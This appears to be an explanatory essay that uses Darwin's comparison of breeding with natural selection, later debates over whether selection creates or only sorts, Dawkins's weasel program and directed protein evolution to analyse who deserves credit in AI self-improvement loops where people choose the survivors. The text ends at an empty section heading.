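# Artificial and natural selection as an analogy for AI self-improvement under human selection

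## Breeding, natural selection and AI loops in which people choose

Artificial selection means changing a population of animals or plants by controlling which of them reproduce. People have bred dogs, cattle, wheat and pigeons this way for thousands of years, mostly without any theory of why it worked. Natural selection is the corresponding process in the wild, where nobody chooses. Individuals differ, some leave more offspring than others, and over many generations the features of those that left more become more common. Charles Darwin began *The Origin of Species* (1859) with a chapter on breeders and used their results to argue that natural selection could produce new species.

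In some methods of improving artificial intelligence, an AI model produces many altered versions of a program, sometimes of the program it runs in. A test or a group of people compares the versions, and the next round starts from those that did best. Developers often call such a system self-improving, even when people wrote the test and decided what to keep. To work out how much of the improvement is due to the system and how much to the people, we first need to ask who did which part of the work. The theory of breeding has terms for describing that division of work.

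### The four parts of selection

Any selection process needs variation, a selection criterion, choice and inheritance. Variation means that the candidates differ. The selection criterion is the standard for comparing them, such as milk yield or a test score. Choice means that candidates that do better by the criterion leave more descendants. Inheritance means that descendants resemble the candidates they came from. Without it, the gains of one round vanish in the next. A pigeon breeder who wants large tails has young birds whose tails differ, an idea of what a good tail looks like, the power to decide which birds mate, and chicks that take after their parents.

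A variant is a single candidate version, and a lineage is a variant and all its descendants. The generator is whatever produces the variants, and the selector is the person or process that determines which of them leave descendants. In pigeon breeding, the generator is biological reproduction and the selector is the breeder.

Biologists usually state the matter more sparely. Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions:

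1. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour.
2. Individuals with different features survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments. This is differential fitness, where fitness means, roughly, the number of descendants a variant leaves.
3. The contributions that parents and their offspring make to future generations correlate, so that fitness is heritable.

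A population will evolve while the three conditions hold. Two of them are variation and inheritance, and the third, that reproduction rates differ, replaces both criterion and choice. Lewontin stressed how general these conditions are. Any mechanism of inheritance will do, including cultural transmission, and reproduction rates can differ for any reason. The individuals need not even compete. For example, two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use still undergo natural selection if one divides faster than the other.

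Lewontin's most striking example is an experiment in which Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed the chemical building blocks of RNA with an enzyme that copies it, then added one RNA molecule as a template. Copying mistakes produced mutants, some of which multiplied faster than the original under particular conditions. With a chemical that inhibits RNA synthesis, the original type doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes; without the inhibitor, both doubled every minute. Starting from equal numbers, in 41 minutes with the inhibitor the original would double ten times and the mutant 20.5 times, so the mutants would outnumber the originals by about 1,450 to one if the materials held out. Lewontin called this natural selection although people had mixed the ingredients, and his conditions for natural selection include nothing about who sets up the experiment.

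The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, found the 1970 wording slightly wrong, since fitness itself need not be heritable. If tall individuals have more offspring than short ones and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller, even if height makes no difference to reproduction from then on. Counting offspring is not always enough either, because how quickly they are produced also matters. In his example, one type splits in two every day and another every two days. Each individual has exactly two offspring, but the faster type grows by a factor of 2 a day and the slower by √2 (about 1.41), so the faster type takes over. He also considered pure culling, in which some individuals die and none reproduce, and was inclined to treat it as only a fragment of the process. By that standard, picking the best item from a batch and stopping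 there is not yet evolution, because there is no next generation to inherit the advantage.

Unlike some writers, Godfrey-Smith did not require variation to be random. In his account, evolution can proceed on directed variation, which arises with some information about what is likely to work, though selection may then explain less of the result. He also drew no line between natural and artificial selection, because he thought the distinction had no theoretical importance within biology. A pigeon loft, a test tube and an AI loop can therefore all meet the conditions. If they do, the population will change, but to assign credit for the result one needs to know where the variants came from and who did the selecting.

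### Methodical, unconscious and natural selection

Darwin cared who was selecting and what they had in mind. He called it methodical selection when a breeder works towards a standard already formed. His example was the merino sheep of Saxony, where men practised selection as a trade. They placed the sheep on a table and studied them as a connoisseur studies a picture. They did this three times, months apart, marking and grading the sheep each time so that the very best would breed.

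Unconscious selection changes a breed without anyone intending it. Darwin's example was a man who keeps pointers, tries to get good dogs and breeds from his best, with "no wish or expectation of permanently altering the breed". Darwin had no doubt that this habit, continued for centuries, would modify any breed. The pointer is a slightly awkward example, because he also reported the belief that crosses with foxhounds had caused most of its change. A clearer example came from the livestock writer William Youatt. Mr Buckley and Mr Burgess each kept a flock of Leicester sheep, bred purely from Robert Bakewell's original stock for over fifty years, and the two flocks came to look like different varieties, which neither owner could have expected. Chance can also make two closed flocks diverge, however, so the sheep are better evidence that breeds change unintentionally than that their owners'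 preferences changed them.

One breed can pass through both kinds of selection. Darwin supposed that the fantail pigeon may have descended from a bird with only fourteen tail feathers, somewhat expanded. Whoever first preferred that bird had no idea what its descendants would become, and breeders could not aim for a fantail until something like one existed.

Darwin gave the name natural selection to the "preservation of favourable variations and the rejection of injurious variations" in the wild. He illustrated it with an imaginary case. Suppose that deer become more common, or other prey scarcer, in the season when wolves are hungriest. The swiftest and slimmest wolves then have the best chance of surviving, provided they stay strong enough to bring down their prey. He saw no more reason to doubt this than to doubt that people can make greyhounds faster, either through careful selection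 or because each owner simply keeps the best dogs. He also cited a report from a Mr Pierce of two kinds of wolf in the Catskill Mountains, a light, greyhound-like one that pursues deer and a bulkier, shorter-legged one that more often attacks sheep.

### How Darwin argued from breeders to new species

Darwin wrote that unconscious selection was the more important kind for his purpose. This makes sense because the pointer owner has no plan for the breed. Selection in his kennel consists only of some dogs leaving more puppies than others, which also happens in the wild.

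Darwin's full argument has more steps. White, Hodge and Radick (2021), in *Darwin's Argument by Analogy*, read it as an argument from proportion (1 is to 2 as 5 is to what?), a form of reasoning that goes back to Greek mathematics. Their chapter *An Analysis of Darwin's Argument by Analogy* lays it out roughly as follows.

1. Breeders discriminate systematically. They go on favouring the same traits, and new domestic varieties result.
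2. The struggle for existence, Darwin's phrase for the pressures on creatures that must survive and reproduce in a hard world, also discriminates systematically, in favour of traits that help a creature cope. So it too can create new varieties.
3. Natural selection is therefore to wild varieties as artificial selection is to domestic ones. Exchange the middle terms, and natural selection is to artificial selection as the wild products are to the domestic products.
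4. Natural selection is much the more powerful of the two, and greater causes have greater effects. It should therefore produce new species as well as new varieties.

Exchanging the middle terms of a numerical proportion keeps it true. If 2 is to 4 as 5 is to 10, then 2 is to 5 as 4 is to 10. With causes, the exchange gives no such exact answer, and White and colleagues point out that only empirical inquiry can establish the missing term. Breeders had made varieties but not species, so the last step goes beyond anything seen in breeding and depends on the claim that natural selection is far stronger than breeders' selection.

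They also explain that Darwin wanted the analogy to help him meet a standard of argument called *vera causa*, or "true cause". A scientist had to show, on evidence independent of the thing to be explained, that the proposed cause exists and is strong enough to produce the effect, and then that it did produce it. Selective breeding on farms helped Darwin show that his proposed cause was strong enough and that it had produced the effect.

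Naturalists often said that domestic breeds revert to their ancestral form when they run wild. If so, breeding would reveal nothing about lasting change, and Darwin's argument would fail at the start. Darwin answered that he had looked for facts to support this claim and found none, and that many breeds could not survive in the wild long enough to test it. Reversion would damage his case only if breeds reverted while their conditions stayed the same, and the experience of breeders of cart-horses, racehorses and cattle contradicted this.

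Scholars still disagree about what Darwin was comparing with what. In *Darwin's analogy between artificial and natural selection*, Sterrett (2002) matches methodical selection with the principle of divergence in nature, and unconscious selection with the principle of extinction. The popular story that Darwin discovered natural selection by watching breeders is probably wrong. According to White and colleagues, he at first insisted in his 1838 notebooks that nothing like selective breeding happened in the wild, and he reversed that view only near the end of the year.

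### People select for themselves

In the fourth chapter of the *Origin*, Darwin argues that natural selection is more powerful than selection by people by contrasting the two. People can act only on "external and visible characters", whereas in the wild a difference in any internal organ or in general constitution can affect survival. People select traits for their own benefit, while natural selection preserves only traits that benefit the creature that has them. Breeders rarely make an animal use the feature they prize. They feed long-beaked and short-beaked pigeons the same food and keep long-woolled and short-woolled sheep in the same climate. They shelter weak animals through the bad season and do not let the males fight for mates. They often start from some half-monstrous form that caught their eye. They also have only a few years or decades to work, while natural selection has whole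 geological periods.

The short-beaked tumbler, a fancy pigeon, is a clear example of breeders selecting for their own good. Darwin repeated a claim that more of the best birds die in the egg than get out of it, so fanciers help them hatch. A wild population could evolve such a short beak only if the chicks could still get out, because their beaks were harder or their shells thinner. Fanciers selected only for the adult's beak and helped the chicks that couldn't hatch on their own.

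Darwin concluded that anyone who selects for one trait will almost certainly also modify others without meaning to, because traits tend to vary together. He called this correlation of growth. Pigeons with short beaks have small feet, for example, and breeders believed that long limbs nearly always came with a long head.

The contrasts are less clear than the passage's rhetoric suggests. In the same book, Darwin credits skilled breeders with seeing differences that he tried and failed to see, and describes unconscious selection acting over centuries. Some cases are intermediate. Where people left their domestic animals to find their own food, Darwin thought that natural selection would shape those animals too. Choice also occurs in the wild. He reported that one pied peacock was a great favourite with the hens, and he thought that female birds choosing mates over thousands of generations might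 alter the males much as a fancier alters bantams. However, a peahen choosing a mate, like the pointer owner, has no intended breed in mind. Burnett (2009), in *Savage Selection*, concludes that artificial and natural selection look more like a continuous spectrum than two separate things, and these mixed cases support that view. Since the word "artificial" covers a range of arrangements, it is more informative to say which of the four parts people controlled.

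### Wallace's objection to the word "selection"

Alfred Russel Wallace, who had arrived at natural selection independently, thought Darwin had invited confusion by using "selection" for both breeding and the natural process, since selecting is something a person does. In a letter to Darwin of 2 July 1866, he complained that intelligent readers kept misunderstanding the theory. He cited a recent journal article that accused Darwin of blindness for not seeing that natural selection, like breeding, needs an intelligent "chooser" to watch over it, and a similar recent criticism by the French philosopher Paul Janet.

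Wallace blamed the term, the constant comparison with breeders and Darwin's habit of writing about Nature as if she were a person. He proposed replacing "natural selection" with "survival of the fittest", which the philosopher Herbert Spencer had coined in 1864. He argued that Spencer's phrase stated the facts plainly, while Darwin's was a metaphor and partly incorrect, because in the wild special variations are not so much picked out as the worst ones are exterminated. He also noticed that Darwin sometimes used "natural selection" for the preservation of favourable variations and sometimes for the resulting change. The Darwin Correspondence Project's *Survival of the fittest* describes how Wallace went through his own copy of the *Origin*, crossing out "natural selection" and pencilling in "survival of the fittest".

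The botanist Asa Gray had already objected in 1857, before the book was published, that the term made selection sound like an agent, and Darwin had answered that he used it much as a geologist uses "denudation". The Darwin Correspondence Project's *Natural Selection* traces the dispute through his letters, where he admitted that it was a "bad term" and said that if he could start again he would write "natural preservation". In the third edition of 1861 he conceded that natural selection, taken literally, was a misnomer, but argued that nobody objects when chemists speak of "elective affinities", although an acid does not elect the base it combines with. Darwin Online's side-by-side comparison of the editions shows that by 1869 he had changed "misnomer" to "false term".

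Darwin's friendly reply to Wallace, dated 5 July 1866, conceded less than it seemed to. He agreed about the advantages of Spencer's expression and called the point about the double meaning unanswerable. But he objected that "survival of the fittest" could not be the subject of a verb, and that "natural selection" was already widely used at home and abroad. He also still saw some advantage in connecting natural with artificial selection, though he said he had probably exaggerated it before. Whether "natural selection" lasted, he wrote, would have to depend on the survival of the fittest. In the fifth edition, of 1869, he added Spencer's phrase to the title of the fourth chapter and at thirteen places in the text, but kept "natural selection" as well.

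Spencer's phrase, "survival of the fittest," was also misunderstood. Readers took it to mean survival of the strongest, and the critic James Martineau read it as survival of the better, which Spencer had to correct. Wallace was right on the narrow point that nobody chooses which wolves survive. But Darwin's argument depended on what breeding and natural selection have in common, and using the word "selection" for both kept that in view.

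### Human-curated self-improvement

Wallace's contemporaries imagined that someone was doing the choosing in natural selection, when no one was. With AI, the risk is often the opposite. Someone who watches a program test and discard thousands of versions of itself overnight can easily overlook the people who decided what the test would reward.

Human-curated self-improvement is a loop in which an AI system helps produce its successors while people set the criterion or choose the survivors. The AI system must contribute to the variants, because if engineers write every new version by hand, the process is ordinary software development. People must control the criterion or the choice, but need not control both. A team may write a test once and let a computer apply it, or it may read the outputs and keep its favourites without writing down a standard, which is close to what the pointer owner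 did. A system that set its own criterion and picked its own survivors would not meet the definition, even if people had built it and paid to run it. Fitness in such a loop is the share of further runs that a variant receives, and inheritance is usually the copying of code or of a model's learned parameters.

The table compares four cases. The laboratory enzymes come from directed evolution, which improves proteins through repeated rounds of variation and selection. The coding agent is an AI program that edits its own source code and is then evaluated on a test that people wrote.

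| Case | Variation | Criterion | Choice | Inheritance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fancy pigeons | Differences that arise in reproduction, which the fancier does not design | The fancier's idea of a good bird | The fancier, who decides which birds mate | Chicks resemble their parents |
| Laboratory enzymes | Changes that researchers introduce into a gene, often at random | The property the researchers want and measure | The researchers, who keep the best performers | Copying of the gene |
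| Self-rewriting coding agent | The agent's own edits to its code | A test that people wrote | Software that applies the scores under rules people set | Copying of the code |
| Wild populations | Differences that arise in reproduction, which nobody designs | Nobody sets one; the conditions of life determine what helps | Nobody; some individuals leave more offspring | Offspring resemble their parents |

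## Whether selection creates improvements or only sorts them

We could say that pigeon fanciers made the fantail over many generations, or that reproduction made it and the fanciers only picked it out. Darwin and his critics disagreed in the same way about natural selection, and biologists and philosophers still do.

In the first chapter of the *Origin*, Darwin wrote that nature gives successive variations and people add them up in directions useful to them. *Darwinism, Stated by Darwin himself*, an anthology of his writings, includes a fuller version, in which people neither cause variability nor can prevent it, but can "select, preserve, and accumulate" the variations they receive. Most of the argument is about accumulation. A pigeon breeder who chooses once gets only the best bird already in the loft, but one who keeps choosing among the offspring of earlier choices can produce a bird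 unlike any in the original flock.

In *The Variation of Animals and Plants Under Domestication, Volume II* (1868), Darwin wrote that perhaps the best proof of what selection had done was that varieties of an animal or plant differ most in the part people value most. Varieties of a fruit tree differ mainly in their fruit, garden flowers in their flowers, and vegetables in the seeds, roots or leaves that people eat. Nothing in plant reproduction would make each species vary most in the part gardeners want. The pattern is therefore good evidence that gardeners' choices shaped the varieties, but it does not show where the differences came from.

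### The architect and the fallen stones

Darwin ended the book by comparing selection to an architect who has to build without cut stone, using only the fragments at the foot of a cliff. The architect picks wedge-shaped pieces for the arches, long ones for the lintels and flat ones for the roof. If the result were a noble building, Darwin wrote, "we should admire his skill and regard him as the paramount power". The stones are indispensable to the building, as variations are to a finished organism. *The Creativity of Natural Selection* (Beatty, 2016) quotes an earlier, stronger version from the same volume. There Darwin said that we should admire the architect even more than if he had used stones shaped for the purpose, and that variability "sinks to a quite subordinate position" beside selection.

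Darwin also used the comparison to explain what he meant by calling variations accidental. The shape of each stone has causes, such as the type of rock, the lines along which it splits, and the storm or earthquake that brought it down. The shape is accidental only in relation to the stone's use, because none of those causes had anything to do with arches. Beatty notes that biologists still use this idea of chance variation, in which whatever causes a new variant to appear has nothing to do with whether it will be useful. Some variants can still be more common than others, just as a cliff of slate produces many flat stones and few wedges, whatever the architect needs.

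Darwin was responding to writers who claimed that natural selection explains nothing unless we know the exact cause of each small difference between individuals. He imagined showing a building to someone who knew nothing about construction, and explaining why wedges went into the arches and flat stones onto the roof. He thought it would be unreasonable for that person to complain of having learned nothing just because nobody could explain the shape of each stone.

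Darwin's comparison with an architect has two weaknesses. An architect has a plan, so the comparison fits methodical selection better than it fits the pointer owner's selection or natural selection. It also leaves out inheritance, which lets improvements accumulate. A fancier who breeds from a good bird gets more birds like it, but putting a good wedge-shaped stone into an arch does not make the cliff produce better ones.

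### Gray's streams and Darwin's reply

Even Darwin's friends thought he had given selection too much credit. In March 1860 the geologist Charles Lyell wrote in his journal that natural selection combined the Hindu gods Vishnu the preserver and Shiva the destroyer but lacked Brahma the creator. In his view, selection could keep or remove things, but nothing new would appear without what he called the "variety-making" power.

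Asa Gray, who had earlier objected to the term "natural selection", proposed that God supplied the missing power. In essays later collected in *Darwiniana* (1876), he advised Darwin to assume that variation had been led along beneficial lines. He compared natural selection to gravity, which makes streams flow downhill, though someone may still have assigned their channels. If the streams formed useful lines of irrigation, he argued, we should suspect design. Gray accepted selection but disagreed with Darwin about variation, which he thought was directed.

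Darwin replied with the architect's stones, arguing that few people would say the Creator shaped rocks so that a builder could use them. He asked whether the Creator then made the pigeon's crop and tail feathers vary so that fanciers could breed their "grotesque" pouters and fantails, or made dogs vary so that men could have a breed with jaws fitted to pin down a bull. If not, Darwin saw no reason to believe that the variations of wild animals were planned, since they are of the same kind and come from the same laws. He added that many variations are useless or harmful to the creatures that have them. These variations, and the excess of offspring that leads to the struggle for existence, would seem superfluous if the useful ones had been arranged in advance. Still, he admitted that an omniscient Creator must foresee everything, and he thought this difficulty as insoluble as that of free will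 and predestination.

The reply works well against Gray's claim that variation tends towards what is beneficial. It is weaker against the more modest claim that variation favours some directions over others for reasons unrelated to benefit. Darwin made such a claim himself in the same chapter, where he wrote that a part which has once varied generally goes on varying in the same direction, so a breeder can easily exaggerate the change. If so, the breeder chooses the direction, but reproduction helps the breeder continue in it.

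### Sober's classroom and Neander's reply

In *The Nature of Selection*, the philosopher Elliott Sober (1984) made a secular case that selection only sorts. His example is a classroom that admits only children who can read at third-grade level. The admission rule explains why everyone in the room reads at that level, but to explain why Sam, one of the children, can read that well, we need to know how he learned to read. Sober thought that natural selection likewise explains why a population consists of individuals with certain traits, while each individual has its traits because of what it inherited and how it developed.

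In *What selection can and cannot explain*, Helgeson (2013) presents Sober's claim that selection cannot explain why an individual has the traits it does "rather than the very same individual having different traits". Consider one slim, fast wolf. If slim wolves had not left more offspring in the past, this wolf's parents might never have existed. A heavier wolf might then be living in its place, but it would be a different wolf. So selection affects which wolves exist without giving any particular wolf a different body. Helgeson defends Sober against the philosopher Bence Nanay, who Helgeson thinks criticised a different claim.

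The wolf example assumes that an individual could not have had a different origin, a view called origin essentialism. Birch (2012), in *The negative view of natural selection*, finds it surprising that what a biological theory can explain should depend on such a question. He argues that Sober's argument, which Denis Walsh and Joel Pust later strengthened, relies on a flawed test of what is relevant to an explanation. The test is counterfactual, meaning that it depends on what would have been true if selection had gone differently.

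In *Pruning the Tree of Life*, Karen Neander (1995) made a different objection, arguing that Sober's picture fits a single round of selection but not cumulative selection, in which each round starts from the survivors of the last. Sam's classroom has no next round, because nobody in it produces new pupils who resemble those the teacher admitted. It is therefore similar to the pure culling that Godfrey-Smith regarded as only a fragment of evolution.

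Selection can make a useful combination of mutations more likely in later rounds by spreading the first mutation, which gives the second more places to complete the combination. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a useful trait needs mutation A and then mutation B, that B arises in one birth in a million, and that the population has a million births per generation. While only one newborn per generation carries A, B will arise in a carrier of A about once in a million generations. If A is useful by itself and spreads until every newborn carries it, B will arise in a carrier of A about once per generation. The combination is then a million times more likely, although the chance of B at any single birth has not changed.

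This answers Lyell's complaint without relying on Gray's reply. Mutation is still accidental in Darwin's sense, since B's usefulness does not cause it to arise. But the population would probably never have had A and B together if A had not spread first.

Neander took her point to show that selection also helps explain why individuals have their traits. Someone who agrees with Sober can reject that inference and still accept the arithmetic. As Birch points out, sceptics allow that selection may explain why types of trait arise in a population. They deny only that it explains why a particular individual has one. When we assign credit for an improvement, we are usually asking about the population. For example, a greyhound breeder claims to have produced faster greyhounds, not to have made a particular dog faster than it would otherwise have been.

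### A phrase from random letters

The biologist Richard Dawkins (1986), in *The Blind Watchmaker*, used a short computer program to show how much difference accumulation makes. The target was a line from *Hamlet*, "Methinks it is like a weasel", which has 28 characters including the spaces. Each character can be any of 27 symbols, the 26 letters and the space. The number of possible strings is therefore

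27 × 27 × … × 27 (28 times) = 27²⁸ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁴⁰.

If a computer typed complete strings at random and kept only a perfect match, it would need about 10⁴⁰ attempts on average. At a billion attempts per second, this would take roughly 4 × 10²³ years, nearly thirty trillion times the age of the universe.

Dawkins's program started from a random string and made many copies of it, with occasional errors. It picked the copy that most resembled the target, however slightly, and copied it to make the next generation. In three runs it reached the target after 43, 64 and 41 generations. A fair comparison should count strings rather than generations, since each generation contained many copies. But even with a thousand copies per generation, 64 generations would produce only 64,000 strings.

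The difference comes from the scoring. Suppose a typist learns after every keystroke whether the letter is right. Each of the 28 positions takes at most 27 tries, and right letters stay in place while the typist works on the others, so the phrase takes at most 28 × 27 = 756 tries. If the typist learns only whether the whole phrase is right, the maximum rises to 27²⁸. The program worked because it kept partial matches and built on them. Without credit for partial matches, the same copying and the same errors would have done no better than blind guessing.

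Dawkins warned that the example was misleading in one respect, because he had typed in the target before the program ran, whereas evolution has no distant goal. A half-finished phrase survived in his program because it resembled the target, while a half-developed wing or eye in the wild must help its owner at the time. Opponents of evolution have often objected that the answer was in the program from the start. They are right about where the answer came from, but this does not undermine the arithmetic, because a random search for the same target would still have taken 10⁴⁰ attempts. The example shows how powerful accumulation is once a suitable selection criterion exists, but it does not show where a criterion comes from. Dawkins supplied this one himself by choosing the phrase and deciding that near misses should count.

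### Whether selection runs out of variation

The program never ran short of letters, because any symbol could appear at any position in any generation. Real populations may run short of useful variation, and selection then has to stop until the generator produces something new. In that case, more of the improvement is due to the generator.

Beatty shows that when Darwin's successors argued over whether natural selection is creative, the central question was whether it creates improvements or only sorts them. Those who considered it creative held that selection, rather than the appearance of a new variant, begins evolutionary change, and that selection is partly responsible for the variation it acts on.

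Darwin's architect analogy supports the claim about beginnings, because the stones may have lain under the cliff for thousands of years before the architect arrived. Darwin's imaginary wolves are similar, since they already differ in build before a change in their prey starts selection. But the *Origin* at first contained a second story, in which change begins when a wolf is born with a new taste in prey. Darwin cut it from the fifth edition after the engineer Fleeming Jenkin criticised it. Darwin believed that offspring blend their parents' traits, so a single unusual wolf's cubs would inherit half of its peculiarity, their cubs a quarter, and the tenth generation less than a thousandth. In response, Darwin assumed that populations always contain plenty of useful variation, shared among many individuals. This was a retreat, but Beatty observes that it made selection more important, because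 selection no longer depended on the chance appearance of an unusual individual.

August Weismann used breeders' results to defend the claim that selection supplies its own variation. If a breeder selects the birds with the longest tail feathers in a flock, the average length rises in the next generation and the whole range moves up with it, so some birds have longer feathers than any in the original flock. The breeder then selects those birds, and the range moves up again. Weismann said that Japanese cocks had acquired their six-foot tail feathers this way, not through the sudden appearance of a bird with feathers that long.

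Hugo de Vries and Thomas Hunt Morgan, two leading early geneticists, denied that the range keeps moving. They pointed out that selection in breeding experiments works for a while and then stalls, because the population has run out of inherited differences and further progress has to wait for a new mutation. De Vries therefore called natural selection a sieve that "creates nothing" and only sifts what goes into it. William Castle, who had bred black-hooded rats until some were entirely black and others entirely white, at first thought he had proved them wrong by showing that selection had altered the gene for the hood. He eventually conceded that a simpler explanation fitted his results better: several genes affected the coat, and he had been eliminating some of their versions.

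With several genes, however, both sides can be partly right. Suppose that ten genes each have a "plus" version that lengthens a feather, that each plus version has a frequency of 10% in the population, and that birds inherit one copy of each gene, independently of the others. The chance that a bird has all ten plus versions is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, so such a bird almost certainly does not exist. If selection raises each frequency to 90%, the chance becomes 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, without any new mutation. Weismann was right that selection can produce kinds of birds that did not exist before. Morgan was also right, because once a bird has all ten plus versions, lengthening the feather further requires a mutation in an eleventh gene.

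The biologists of the Modern Synthesis, who combined genetics with Darwin's theory in the 1930s and 1940s, mostly sided with Darwin. *Darwin, Darwinism, and the Creativity of Natural Selection* quotes one of them, Theodosius Dobzhansky, calling selection "much more than a sieve". Julian Huxley was more even-handed, writing in 1942 that neither mutation nor selection alone creates anything important in evolution, but that the two together do. In the second part of his essay (2019), Beatty argues that selection's power to start and direct change remained central to what people meant by Darwinism.

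### Biased mutation as a source of direction

In *Why we don't want another "Synthesis"* (2017), the evolutionary biologist Arlin Stoltzfus thinks that the Modern Synthesis gave mutation too small a role. He says its founders compared selection to a sculptor or composer and mutation to the clay or the notes. In their view, mutation supplied raw material but never direction. That division of roles depended on their belief that natural populations always hold enough variation for selection to act on without a new mutation occurring first.

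Evidence from proteins made this hard to maintain as a general rule. In the 1960s biochemists began comparing the same protein in different species. The differences looked like a series of single replacements, each starting as one mutation and then spreading through the species, rather than many genes shifting slightly at once. In 1969 two pairs of researchers, King and Jukes, and Kimura and Maruyama, produced mathematical models of this process. In these models the rate of evolution is the rate at which new mutations of some kind arise, multiplied by the probability that one of them spreads to the whole population.

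The same multiplication shows how mutation can affect the direction of change. Imagine that a population could improve through either of two mutations. Mutation A arises ten times as often as mutation B, but B is twice as beneficial. For small benefits, the probability that a new mutation spreads is roughly proportional to its benefit. The odds that A takes over before B are then

10 × ½ = 5 to 1,

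so the population ends up with the less beneficial change about 83% of the time. This holds when useful mutations are rare and the first to succeed usually settles the matter. If the population already contains many carriers of both, A's head start no longer matters and B should win. Whether a bias in the generator affects the outcome thus depends on whether selection has to wait for new variants.

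Stoltzfus and David McCandlish looked for this effect in *Mutational Biases Influence Parallel Adaptation* (2017). Some changes to the letters of DNA, known as transitions, arise more often than others for chemical reasons. They collected protein changes that had evolved independently more than once, apparently because they were useful, and found far more transitions than expected if mutation rates made no difference. These cases make it hard to claim that mutation never affects the direction of adaptation, but many came from laboratory experiments and well-studied traits, so they do not show how common the effect is in nature.

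Gray thought variation was guided along useful lines, but transitions are common whether they help or harm, so their frequency doesn't support his view. They are accidental in Darwin's sense, like the shapes of stones that fall from a cliff. Their frequency can still influence what selection produces, just as an architect who builds with the flat stones under a slate cliff will probably make a building with a lot of flat roof.

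Stoltzfus's article is an opinion piece by a long-standing critic of the Modern Synthesis. He allows that the older theory may work well for short-term changes in measurable traits in large, sexually reproducing populations. This covers much of ordinary breeding, where Darwin's ranking of selection above variation is easiest to defend. The ranking is harder to defend for bacteria, where Stoltzfus thinks the older theory's conditions mostly do not apply.

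### Three kinds of credit

Selection only sorts in any one round, but over many rounds it can produce things that nobody could have picked at the start. Asking who made the improvement is therefore too coarse, because people can deserve credit for supplying the parts, accumulating them, or setting the direction in which they accumulate.

Lyell's complaint, the stalled breeding experiments and Sober's classroom all support crediting the generator with supplying the parts. In Sober's example, Sam's ability to read must come from something other than the admission rule. None of the three shows that the generator could have assembled the result by itself. Darwin's architect, Neander's argument and Dawkins's arithmetic are about accumulation. They support crediting whatever keeps each gain and makes it the starting point for the next round, which in Dawkins's program was a few lines of code.

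Credit for direction is harder to assign because it can be shared. Darwin's evidence that varieties differ most in the parts people value suggests that breeders deserve much of it. In the *Hamlet* example, Dawkins deserves nearly all of it, although he chose no strings while the program was running. By Stoltzfus's argument, the generator deserves some of the credit, at least where useful variants are rare and some kinds arise more often than others. Gray wanted to give the generator most of it. He was probably wrong about pigeons and wolves, but he would be right about a generator that did favour useful variants.

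These three kinds of credit can belong to different parties, and none can be expressed as a percentage. A pigeon fancier both sets the direction and accumulates the changes. In a human-curated AI loop, people may set the direction by writing a test, software may accumulate the changes, and an AI model may supply them. If the model has learned from earlier programs which changes tend to work, its proposals are less like stones from a cliff and more like Gray's streams.

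## Directed evolution of proteins

Protein engineers have used both kinds of generator, first random mutation and more recently models that have learned which changes tend to work. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in twenty common kinds. A gene specifies their order, which determines how the chain folds and what the protein can do. Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions. Industry uses them in detergents, drug manufacture and DNA sequencing, often under conditions that no living cell provides.

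Engineers in the 1980s did not know enough about how a gene encodes an enzyme's function to design better enzymes, and they still could not do so reliably when Frances Arnold shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Arnold instead mutated genes, tested the proteins they produced and started again from the best, as she explained in her Nobel lecture, *Innovation by Evolution* (2018). She wrote that fitness here is performance, as defined by the artificial selection she imposed.

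### One round, step by step

In *Exploring protein fitness landscapes by directed evolution* (2009), Romero and Arnold divide the method into choosing a parent, making variants, finding the better ones and repeating. Researchers also have to get cells to make the proteins, so a round has five steps.

1. Researchers choose a parent, which is a gene whose protein already does a little of what they want.
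2. They make a library, a collection of mutant copies of the gene. Often they use error-prone PCR, a version of the standard method for copying DNA that makes extra mistakes. They can also change positions of their own choosing, or recombine pieces of related genes.
3. They put the copies into bacteria or yeast. Each cell grows into a colony that makes one version of the protein.
4. They screen or select. In a screen they measure how well each version performs, typically in plastic plates with 96 small wells. In a selection, in the laboratory's narrower sense of the word, they arrange matters so that cells with a better version outgrow the rest.
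5. They take the gene of the best performer and use it as the parent of the next round.

Five to ten rounds are usually enough. The third step is needed because cells can copy a gene but not a protein. In Spiegelman's test tubes, the same RNA molecule was both copied and selected for its performance, so a good molecule passed on its own advantage. Researchers working with proteins must keep each protein together with its gene, or they could find an excellent enzyme and have no gene to copy for the next round.

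The chemist Pim Stemmer, who introduced recombination into the method in the 1990s, called it "molecular breeding", and Arnold often uses his phrase to explain her work.

### Why the parent matters

For a protein of 300 amino acids, the number of possible sequences is

20 × 20 × … × 20 (300 times) = 20³⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁹⁰.

A parent protein with 300 amino acids has 300 × 19 = 5,700 variants that differ from it by one amino acid, since each position has 19 possible replacements. About 16 million variants differ by two amino acids, and about 31 billion differ by three. Arnold's laboratory could test a few thousand variants at a time, so it could search the single changes well but could test only a tiny fraction of the variants with more changes.

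Most amino acid changes harm a protein. According to Romero and Arnold, 30–50% of single amino acid changes are strongly harmful and only 0.01–1% are beneficial. If 40% are strongly harmful, a protein with one random change has a 60% chance of avoiding serious damage, but a protein with five has only a 0.6⁵ ≈ 8% chance. Researchers therefore usually aim for one or two changes per gene in each round and add more in later rounds.

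As with Dawkins's phrase, keeping each gain greatly reduces the number of tests needed. If 1% of changes are beneficial and their benefits combine, finding two at once takes about 100 × 100 = 10,000 tests, while finding them one after the other takes about 100 + 100 = 200.

Directed evolution only works if the parent protein already shows a trace of the wanted activity. If it shows none, a single change will rarely produce enough to measure, so the researcher has no partial progress to select, like the typist who learns only whether the whole phrase is right. In Arnold's words, directed evolution "can innovate when the innovation is already present". She called existing proteins a gift from evolution, since billions of years of natural selection had found them among vastly more sequences that do nothing. Much of the credit for supplying the parts therefore belongs to natural selection that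 took place before the experiment.

Directed evolution can get stuck even when it starts from a good parent protein. Romero and Arnold picture all possible proteins as a landscape in which height represents performance. On a smooth landscape, like Mount Fuji, every beneficial change leads towards the summit, but on a rugged one, a search that accepts only improvements may stop on a minor peak. Natural evolution often gets further through changes that are neutral or slightly harmful, but a laboratory with a few thousand tests per round can't follow all those paths.

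### Subtilisin in an organic solvent

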